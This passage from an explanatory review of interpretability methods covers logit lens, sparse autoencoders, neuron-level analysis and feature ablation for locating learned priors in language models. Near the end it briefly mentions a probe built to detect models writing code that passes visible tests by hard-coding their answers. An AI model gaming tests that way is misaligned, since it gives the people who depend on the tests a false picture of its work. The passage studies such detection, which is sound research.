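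Most layers correlated with the prior on either nearly all questions or almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only certain layers encode the prior, and that the prior might therefore be separable from the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

The all-or-none pattern is weaker evidence than it appears. With 1,000 tokens, a correlation of about 0.06 is significant at this level, so a layer could reach 100% even if its readouts only slightly resemble the prior. The questions in each task also share most of their prompt. If a layer's readout depends mainly on the shared text, its correlation will be almost the same for every question and will pass the threshold on all of them or none. The logit lens's bias towards certain tokens could produce the same result. Applying the lens to unrelated prompts and correlating those readouts with the prior would test for this.

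A layer's ranking can also correlate highly with the prior when its top token is the correct answer. Suppose a layer ranks 1,000 tokens exactly as the prior does, except that it moves the correct token from last place to first. The correlation falls only from 1 to 0.994. To connect the correlation with errors, researchers could check whether it is higher on the questions that the model answers incorrectly.

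The layers without a correlation are no easier to interpret, because they may contain the prior in a form that the output matrix cannot decode, especially if they are early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, avoids this problem by using the lens only on the last ten layers. Repeating the correlation with a tuned lens would help, but because this lens is trained to match the final output, it could show the prior in layers before the model has computed it.

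### Changing the model's answers

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make the model answer correctly. The simplest method was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt (for ciphers, "do not rely on your prior knowledge on the output"). They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of the task) in two ways, changing either all the layers or only one.

Both versions used low-rank adaptation, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two much smaller trained matrices. Training made 50 passes through 2,000 to 8,000 examples. No answer in the test set appeared in training, as in the answer-disjoint splits used for probes.

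| Method | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| "Do not rely on your prior knowledge" | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The standard errors are at most 2.2 percentage points. The added sentence roughly quadrupled accuracy on counting and more than tripled it on acronyms. Its effect on ciphers was less than twice the standard error of the difference, so it may be due to chance.

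This is the best evidence in the study that the original model can often do these tasks, because the sentence changes no weights and gives no information about the answer. But the sentence may not work by weakening the prior. It might instead make the model work more carefully or write out more steps. Comparing it with a general request for care, such as "check your answer", would help separate these explanations. Changing the prompt also cannot show which layers are responsible.

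In counting, fine-tuning one layer worked better than fine-tuning all of them, by 35 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, in which a model with more adjustable weights learns patterns specific to the training examples. The one-layer figures are for whichever layer performed best, which favours them slightly, but the gap is far too large to result from this choice alone. The best layers were among the earlier ones.

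### The methods that failed

Linear probes did well when the questions were split randomly into training and test sets, but not when the test answers were absent from training. In that case, accuracy started at chance and fell to 0% during training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes were memorising answers.

A probe's accuracy can fall to 0% even if the activations contain the information. If a probe has a separate output for every number and the training set contains no row of 43 letters, each training example lowers the probe's score for 43, because 43 is never correct. The probe will then fail on 43 however clearly the activations represent the length. For words, Zhang and colleagues fed the probe's result into the model's own output matrix, so the probe could in principle produce an unseen word. Its failure is more informative, though training still lowered the scores of words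 outside the training set. For counting, a regression that predicts a single number would be a fairer test, because it can place 43 between 42 and 44.

They also tried two linear steering methods, which change activations along a chosen direction. One used a direction from earlier work that controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from its prior knowledge. This lowered accuracy to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. The other removed a direction that represents how frequent each token is in a large sample of web text. Accuracy fell to 6.7% on acronyms but rose from 11.5% to 19.8% on counting, still far below the result of adding a sentence to the prompt.

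Zhang and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the model encodes the prior in a complex way that linear methods cannot control. But neither direction came from the tasks in the study. The first came from prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that the capital of France is London. The second represents general word frequency, which may differ from the model's preferences when it counts letters. A direction fitted to the counting errors might still work, so the model could encode the prior linearly, along a direction they did not test.

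### Did fine-tuning remove the prior?

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to think that fine-tuning raised accuracy mainly by weakening the model's prior rather than by teaching it the tasks.

The first argument is that the test answers were new. If a fine-tuned model correctly counts 43 letters without having seen 43 as an answer in training, then, on this argument, the original model must already have represented a row of that length. New answers rule out memorising answers one by one, but the model could still have learned a general rule during fine-tuning. A cipher that moves every letter by one place has only 26 letter pairs, and several thousand training words would cover all of them. A model that learned those pairs could decode any new word. It could likewise learn to join first letters into an acronym, and to count 43 letters by interpolating between 42 and 44.

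They also fine-tuned the model on two tasks where the prior should matter little. One was multiplying two three-digit numbers, where nearly every answer is rare in text. The other was writing a given letter a given number of times, such as seven copies of "c". Accuracy rose significantly less on these tasks than on the three with a strong prior, whether they fine-tuned one layer or all of them. If fine-tuning mainly taught new skills, it should have helped as much here. But the tasks also differ in difficulty. Multiplying three-digit numbers requires many intermediate results, and a few thousand examples may be too few to teach it. A closer comparison would keep the task and amount of training the same and vary only how common the answers are.

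The pattern of counting errors comes closer to that comparison. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy fell as rows got longer, as it would if longer rows were harder to count. The prior therefore no longer determined which answers the model got right. But a model that had newly learned to count would show the same pattern, and training on many lengths could also have taught it to expect all numbers about equally.

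The results make it likely that fine-tuning drew on abilities the model already had, especially since the added sentence improved two of the tasks without any training. They do not show how much of the improvement came from a weaker prior. In the equation for a choice between two answers, suppose the prior term favours 30 over 29 by 0.7 and the evidence term favours 29 by 0.5, so the model answers 30. Fine-tuning could change the answer to 29 either by reducing the prior term to 0.3 or by raising the evidence term to 1.0. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers could give the fine-tuned model the prompt that asks for a guess before the input. If its guesses still favoured the same answers, fine-tuning would have strengthened the evidence term and left the prior in place.

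### Why the repaired layer need not be the source

Even if fine-tuning one layer removed the effect of the prior, the prior might have come from a different layer. An early layer's output affects every later layer, so training the early layer can compensate for a preference that arises much later. For example, suppose layer 28 adds 0.7 to the score of 30 for every input. Training layer 5 to represent the length of the row more clearly could give 29 a large enough lead before layer 28 to make the answer correct, even though layer 28 had not changed.

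Research on editing facts supports this objection. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, identifies as carrying a fact with the layers where editing the weights best changes it. The tracing results did not indicate which layer to edit, and the paper suggests that an edit at one layer can override information at an earlier or later layer. A successful repair therefore shows where a change is effective, which may not be where the model stores or uses the prior.

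A study of a similar counting task suggests that the wrong answer can displace the correct one near the end of the network. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among one, two and three. Qwen 2.5 3B answered "1" for almost every word. Yet at the word's last token, linear probes identified the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. The probes were tested on words they had not been trained on, but the possible counts were the same.

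Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer's attention widened it by about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward part by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the change came from the final feed-forward part, which added about 7.5 points. Larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, showed a similar pattern. Datta and colleagues interpret this as late components suppressing a correct answer that the model had already computed.

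The logit lens alone cannot show that the model suppresses the correct answer. Datta and colleagues measured the gap only on questions that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the last layer. It can also widen without any component acting against the correct answer, because probabilities become more extreme when all the logits grow in proportion. But if the wrong answer does overtake the correct one in the last layers, Llama 3 8B may behave the same way when it counts rows of letters. The early layers that Zhang and colleagues found best for fine-tuning would then be a good place to correct the error, but the error would not originate there.

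## Sparse autoencoders: finding the features that respond to an association

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active on a given input, is called a feature. Features can capture properties that researchers have not thought of or labelled in advance, which a linear probe cannot find, and information that the model does not express as a next token, which the logit lens misses. Researchers can search the dictionary for features that respond to an association, such as one that is active on professions the model treats as female.

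The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has numbers, because a model seems to represent more concepts than that. Researchers at Anthropic call this superposition, and argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online journal, that training can produce it if each concept is relevant to only a few texts.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths a, one for each feature:

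a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc has one row of weights per feature, b_enc holds constants, and σ is a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions over a large collection of activations to minimise a loss:

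loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths of all the features. This penalty also makes the active features weaker than they should be, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

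Two other rules avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both kinds of SAE to study which language a model defaults to. The dictionary has tens or hundreds of thousands of features, but only hundreds are active on an input, so researchers only have to check those.

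### What the remainder can hide

Suppose each activation has three numbers and an SAE has learned the four directions below. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all constants are zero. The activation at "nurse" is (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), as in the probe example.

| Feature | Direction | Score at "nurse" | Strength after TopK (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
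| Hospital | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Female | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Machinery | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Night work | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |

JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 would keep the same two features. The reconstruction is 1.1 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) + 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.66, 2.0, −0.88). Subtracting it from the activation leaves a remainder, or reconstruction error, of (−0.16, 0, −0.12).

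The remainder has a squared length of 0.04, less than 1% of the activation's 5.25, but it can still have a large effect on the answer. For example, if the rest of the model computes the logit difference between "she" and "he" as (−5, 0.4, −5) · h, the result is 3.3 in favor of "she". Of this, "hospital" contributes 1.1 and "female" 0.8. The remainder, which the SAE failed to explain, contributes 1.4, more than either feature.

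The remainder limits every later claim about features because it may hold the information about an association when no feature for it is active, and part of that information when one is. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction also changes the model's behaviour, even if no feature is edited. In the example, the logit difference falls from 3.3 to 1.9. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the remainder and changing only the feature's own contribution. Tests that remove features depend on this correction.

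### Searching the dictionary

A search starts with two sets of prompts that differ only in the property of interest. For gender, these could be the same sentences with professions that the model follows with "she" and with professions that it follows with "he". The researcher encodes the activations at one token position and measures how much more often each feature is active on one set than on the other:

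separation score = share of set A on which the feature is active − share of set B on which it is active

A feature active on 27 of 30 "she" prompts and 3 of 30 "he" prompts scores 0.8. Comparing average activation strengths instead would also find features that are active on both sets but stronger on one.

The researcher then reads the passages of ordinary text that most activate the highest-ranking features, because a feature that separates the two sets might respond to women, to hospitals or to the word "nurse". Multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix, which applies the logit lens to that single feature, shows which tokens it promotes. A feature that promotes "she" and "her" is a better candidate than one that promotes "patient".

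Any label based on these passages is a hypothesis, since the researcher chose them for their high activation. EleutherAI, a research group, treats the label as a classifier that predicts where the feature is active. A good label covers most of the text that activates the feature (high recall) and little else (high precision). Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a test of the label should include difficult negative examples. For a feature labelled "female profession", these might be sentences about hospitals that mention no profession and sentences about women that mention no work.

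Testing on new contrasts is essential because, with so many candidate features, some can fit the original prompts by chance. A model with 30 layers and 16,000 features per layer has 480,000 features. If each were active at random on half of all prompts, about 470 would be active on all of five "she" prompts and none of five "he" prompts. As with probes, the new prompts should also contain new professions.

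Researchers repeat the search at every layer, usually with a separate SAE for each, and compare the best scores. Like high probe accuracy, a high score shows only that the association can be decoded at that layer. Unlike a probe, the SAE learned its features without labels.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to find features that respond to whether a model recognises a name and that influence whether it answers a question or declines it. They asked the base versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They used 50% of the remaining entities to search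 for features, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

They ranked features by separation score at the last token of the name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find general features, they took each one's lowest score across the four entity types and excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the top feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

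As a further check, they used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, although some may have appeared in the training data anyway.

Known entities are probably also more famous than unknown ones, so the features may track how often a name appeared in training rather than whether the model can recall facts about it. Testing the features on famous names that the model usually gets wrong would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the features reflect something learned in training that is present before the model retrieves the particular fact.

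To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added their directions to the activations of the instruction-tuned model, at the name's last token and the tokens that end the user's message. As a control, they added ten random features at the same strength. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction to the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity, while adding the "known" direction slightly reduced them. For example, the model had declined to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented one when the "known" direction was added. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

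Adding the "unknown" direction is therefore enough to make the model decline. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about ordinary runs. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. The SAEs came from the base model, so instruction tuning seems to have used a distinction the model already had.

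### SAEs and probes on a board game

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on the moves of Othello games. Researchers like it as a test case because they can compute the true state of the board after every move. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer version on random legal moves and compared what probes and SAEs found at each layer.

Their linear probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held the player's own piece or held the opponent's, and were more accurate at deeper layers. They trained SAEs from ten random starting points, or seeds, and measured how well each feature's strength separated the possible states of each square. The measure was AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From each seed, they took the 50 best features scoring above 0.7. At layer 1, these features mostly concerned corners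 and edges. By layers 2 and 4, many concerned the central squares, whose pieces often change colour.

Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs reveal distinct structure at each layer, whereas probes mainly find whatever helps classification. But their SAE map counts the squares that the best features predict, while their probe map counts the neurons (individual units in the feed-forward parts) whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe's. This difference alone could make the probe map look more diffuse.

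They also searched for features that track stable pieces, which no later move can flip. They computed stability for 104,000 board states and counted the feature-square pairs with an AUROC above 0.8. Most were in layers 2 to 4, so a property can be clearest in the middle of the network even though probes for piece colour keep getting more accurate in later layers. However, they did not train probes for stability, which might have shown the same peak.

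The meaning of the features is also uncertain. Every occupied corner is stable, so a feature that detects an occupied corner also predicts stability there. At layer 2, the two highest scores, about 0.95, were for corner squares. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the "stability" features may instead represent edges and corners, and that the results varied between seeds. SAEs can also miss most features. In an experiment that Du and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi (2024) found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT.

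### Do SAEs improve on simpler methods?

SAE features cannot contain more information than the activation they come from, so a classifier trained on them should beat an ordinary probe only if the features make the property easier to learn, for example from few labelled prompts. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, some studies of Gemma reported an advantage for SAE features, but compared them with probes that saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let ordinary probes combine activations from the whole text, and the apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies also differ in their data and feature selection, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

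Simple directions also do well at changing behaviour. In a benchmark that measures control over Llama 3.1 8B's output language, a direction computed as the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation with SAE features scored 42.3. The first used layer 20 and the second used layer 25, which may explain part of the gap. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on the Stanford University website, mentions that SAEs also perform worse than even simple baselines on another benchmark, AxBench.

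These comparisons all start with a known property, for which an ordinary probe is often the better choice. But an SAE can suggest properties that nobody thought to label. A researcher who uses a probe to look for gender tests only for gender, while the top features of an SAE might show that the model is responding to hospitals.

Features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison by Heap and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs trained on randomised networks received overall interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks in several settings. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to label even in a randomised network. An untrained network is therefore a useful baseline for the search, as it is for probes.

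A feature may also respond to wording rather than meaning. One that seems to represent a language may instead respond to its alphabet, which researchers can test by writing the same sentences in another script. How much this matters depends on the researcher's claim. A feature for the word "nurse" is part of the model's representation of the cue and need not respond when the word is replaced, so it is misleading only if the researcher labels it "female".

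Another limitation of standard SAEs is that they encode each token's activation separately. In "The nurse took off his coat because", attention can carry information from "his" to every later token, but the SAE cannot relate the activation at "coat" to the one at "his". It may split a property that persists through a passage among many features, each active on only some of the tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues address this with a method that, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, separates what the context predicts from what is new at each token. Whether this helps to find a learned association is an open question.

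### Are the features stable?

SAEs trained on the same activations often find different features, although a feature that is part of how the model represents text should appear in each of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers change only the random seed. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare and context-specific ones vary. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify stable features from a single SAE. The best predictor was how many other features point in similar directions, with isolated features less likely to recur.

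The number of active features per input also affects how many directions an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise an experiment with artificial data built from 128 known directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions when it kept 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that stable features exist despite this variation. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set, and that the atoms occur in a rich enough range of combinations. They then prove that the atoms are essentially unique, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

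A real SAE has fewer features than there are atoms, so it can only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues prove that it still recovers the most common atoms if it is sufficiently accurate and allows the right number of active features. An SAE with m features recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. If T(m) were 0.02 and C were 2, the SAE would recover every atom active in at least 4% of texts. A larger SAE has a smaller T(m), so it keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. The theory therefore predicts that small SAEs share many features with all larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both.

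To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, rarely matched, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

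The results are good evidence that SAEs do not divide activations arbitrarily, and the theory fits the finding that rare features are the unstable ones. But matching directions could also arise without atoms if similar training leads to similar solutions. The tests used only embedding models, so the figures may differ for the residual stream of a model that generates text.

Increasing the dictionary size can make an association harder to find. In the study's smallest SAE, one feature was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap", and seemed to represent words beginning with "a". In an SAE four times as large, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% and 34%. The larger SAE had new features for "ab" and "ap", and their directions contained part of the direction for "a". A feature for "nurse" could absorb the direction for "female" in the same way.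 The "female" feature would then be inactive at "nurse", and a search would miss an association that the activation contains.

A small SAE can also merge two atoms that often occur together. If nurses in its training texts are usually women, it may learn a single feature for "nurse" and "woman". That feature would be active in a sentence about a male nurse even if the model does not represent him as female, so the search would falsely indicate that the model had made the association in that sentence.

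In the largest SAEs, the feature for "a" recovered, as the theory predicts. Allowing more active features in the smaller SAEs also removed the dip. Repeating a search with several SAE sizes and sparsity levels is therefore a sensible check.

### Features or neurons

Some researchers now question whether a learned dictionary is necessary. The obvious alternative is to use single neurons, whose activations are intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward part. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, in which there are more features than neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that the two are distinct. A neuron could respond to several features for other reasons, so polysemanticity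 does not prove superposition.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured the output of the feed-forward part, where each number mixes the effects of many neurons, rather than the neurons themselves.

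A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features follow a single neuron. The others varied with the random seed, but they represented many interpretable concepts that individual neurons do not. A learned dictionary can therefore add features that the neurons don't provide, but those features are less stable.

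The strongest claims for neurons come from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods and is reporting its own work. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, its researcher Nick Cammarata presents what he calls a working hypothesis. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In his view, most neurons that look polysemantic have expanded from one meaning to related ones, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He describes the figures as preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

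Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those networks to a neutral value raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject.

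Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but not a significant update for the field, according to IBTimes UK's report *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He objected that its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Some OpenAI staff were far more enthusiastic, and one called the essay a possible landmark in the history of science.

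The size of the advance is also hard to judge. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading the new figure of 90% as a like-for-like improvement. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports a closer comparison, Cammarata's new estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. But this estimate still uses a different criterion from the 2023 one, as well as different tools.

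Neurons have a clear advantage for locating a prior because they are part of the model, so describing an activation by its neurons leaves no reconstruction error and does not depend on a random seed. But they exist only in the feed-forward parts, whereas an SAE on the residual stream also covers what attention has brought in. In the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a partial account of each neuron may not give a complete picture of what neurons do together. Leaving out weak activations creates a problem similar to ignoring an SAE's remainder. An average loss increase of 2.9% is small, but it could include a large effect on the few tokens, such as pronouns, where an association decides the answer.

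## Removing features: which ones change the model's answers

A feature that is active when an association is present may have no effect on the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect with feature ablation, in which they remove the feature during a run and let the later layers continue from the altered activation.

### Subtracting a feature's contribution

A feature adds its strength f times its direction d to the activation h. To remove a set of features, researchers subtract what each one adds:

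h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

In the earlier example, the activation at "nurse" was (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), and the "female" feature had the direction (0, 1, 0) and a strength of 2.0. Subtracting this feature leaves (0.5, 0, −1.0), and the logit difference between "she" and "he" falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Subtracting the "hospital" feature as well lowers it to 1.4. The logit for "she" is still higher although no active feature is left, because the subtraction keeps the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

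If a feature has a strength of about 3 on nearly every prompt, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never normally enters. Researchers can set the feature to its average strength instead, which removes only the variation between prompts.

As in amnesic probing, researchers compare the result with a random removal, here of the same number of features. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a random set is too weak a comparison unless its features are also about as strong as the ones being tested. The model must still produce a well-formed answer, because a removal that turns "she" into an arbitrary word is not evidence about gender. The test prompts should also be new, as in the search for features.

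### The features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to test whether the features a probe reads are the ones that affect the model's answer. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, along with negated versions. They told the model to answer incorrectly and recorded whether it chose "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction w in the activations after layer 20 at the last prompt token. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

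An SAE splits the probe's score into one term per feature:

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Each feature's term is its strength times its alignment with the probe, w · d. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of their alignment and, separately, by sensitivity, which is how much the logit difference between "True" and "False" changes for a small change in the feature's strength. The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100s shared 12 features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

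They then removed equal numbers of features that ranked high on both lists, features that ranked high only on the probe's list, and random features. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Every output was still either "True" or "False". The probe's own reading moved by 24% when the probe-only features were removed, but by only 5% when the shared ones were.

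The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Probe-only features therefore seem to have some effect on the answer, but how much less than shared features is uncertain.

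### Alignment and activity

A feature can point in almost the same direction as the probe and still contribute little to the probe's average score because it is rarely active. Suppose one feature has an alignment of 0.9 but is active on only 1% of statements, with a strength of 2. On average it adds 0.9 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.018 to the score. A second feature has an alignment of 0.2 but is active on 80% of statements, with a strength of 5, so it adds 0.8 on average, more than 40 times as much. A ranking by alignment places the first feature higher, although removing it would change nothing on 99% of statements.

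To account for strength, Tiwari and colleagues trained a selection to reproduce the probe's score with as few features as possible. Only 3 of the 16 best features by this measure were among the 16 most aligned. The table shows the results of removing 16 features chosen in each way, averaged over five random samples of statements.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
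|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, so a larger disturbance does not explain the shared features' larger effect. Sensitivity alone predicted a feature's effect no better than alignment did, which is unsurprising because neither measure accounts for whether the feature is active.

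The top row shows that removing the features that most moved the probe's reading also changed the most answers, nearly as many as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). This result qualifies the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, because the probe had found a direction that affects the model's answers. It would still be a mistake to identify the features behind that direction from the probe's weights alone, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way.

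A feature that is equally active on true and false statements adds the same amount to the probe's score for both, so it doesn't help the probe tell them apart, however strong it is. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore multiply a feature's alignment by the difference between its average strengths on the two classes. If the second feature above had an average strength of 4 on both, the result would be zero.

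### Which way the answers changed

Removing the shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0% in a test on 800 statements. 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers).

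Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is correct. The experiment shows that the features influence which of the two words the model gives, but not that they carry the model's judgement of the facts. A feature that only favoured the word "True", which would be a learned prior, could produce the same pattern. Requiring a well-formed answer does not rule this out, because a model that answered "False" to everything would also meet that requirement.

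Among statements without a negation, removing 16 shared features changed 24% of the answers about Spanish translations but none of those about classes of animals. The model may have had a large initial preference for one answer on the animal statements, which a small shift would not reverse. Reporting the change in logit difference as well would show such shifts, which a count of changed answers misses. Tiwari and colleagues studied one model, one layer and one SAE in detail, so the percentages may not hold for others.

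An attempt to repeat the analysis on Qwen3-8B failed because the SAE missed most of the probe's signal. The probe detected code that passes visible tests by hard-coding their answers. Only 26% of its signal was in the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest was in the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Removing the aligned features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the actual activation. Researchers should therefore check how much of a probe's signal the SAE captures before interpreting the effect of removing features.

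### Effects on a probe and effects on an answer

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, removed features and measured the effect on a probe instead of on the model's answers. They used pairs of English words from the WordNet database that were synonyms, antonyms, or a specific and a general term such as "dog" and "animal". Probes predicted the relation between the two words in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each relation, Diera and Scherp selected the features with the largest probe weights from a total of 32,768, taking 256 for Llama 3.1 and 296 for the smaller models.

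They tested necessity by removing the features from pairs that had the relation, and counted how often the probe stopped predicting it. They tested sufficiency by adding the features to unrelated pairs, and measured how much more often the probe chose the relation. The effects were large only in Llama 3.1:

| Relation | Change after adding features | Prediction lost after removing features |
|---|---|---|
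| Antonym | 79 points | 62% |
| More specific term | 75 points | 41% |
| More general term | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonym | 66 points | 24% |

Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Adding features easily produces the prediction, but removing them often fails to stop it. Diera and Scherp conclude from this that the model encodes the relation to a more general term redundantly, in many features.

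These results concern the probe, whose prediction can change even if no later layer of the model responds. Removing a feature lowers a linear probe's score by the feature's strength times its weight in the probe. Diera and Scherp had picked the features with the largest weights, so some effect was almost guaranteed, and removing random features was bound to have a smaller one. They explicitly do not claim an effect on the model's next token. Tiwari and colleagues shifted a probe's reading by 24% while changing only 6% of answers, so the redundancy may come from how the probe spreads its weights rather than from how the model uses the relation.

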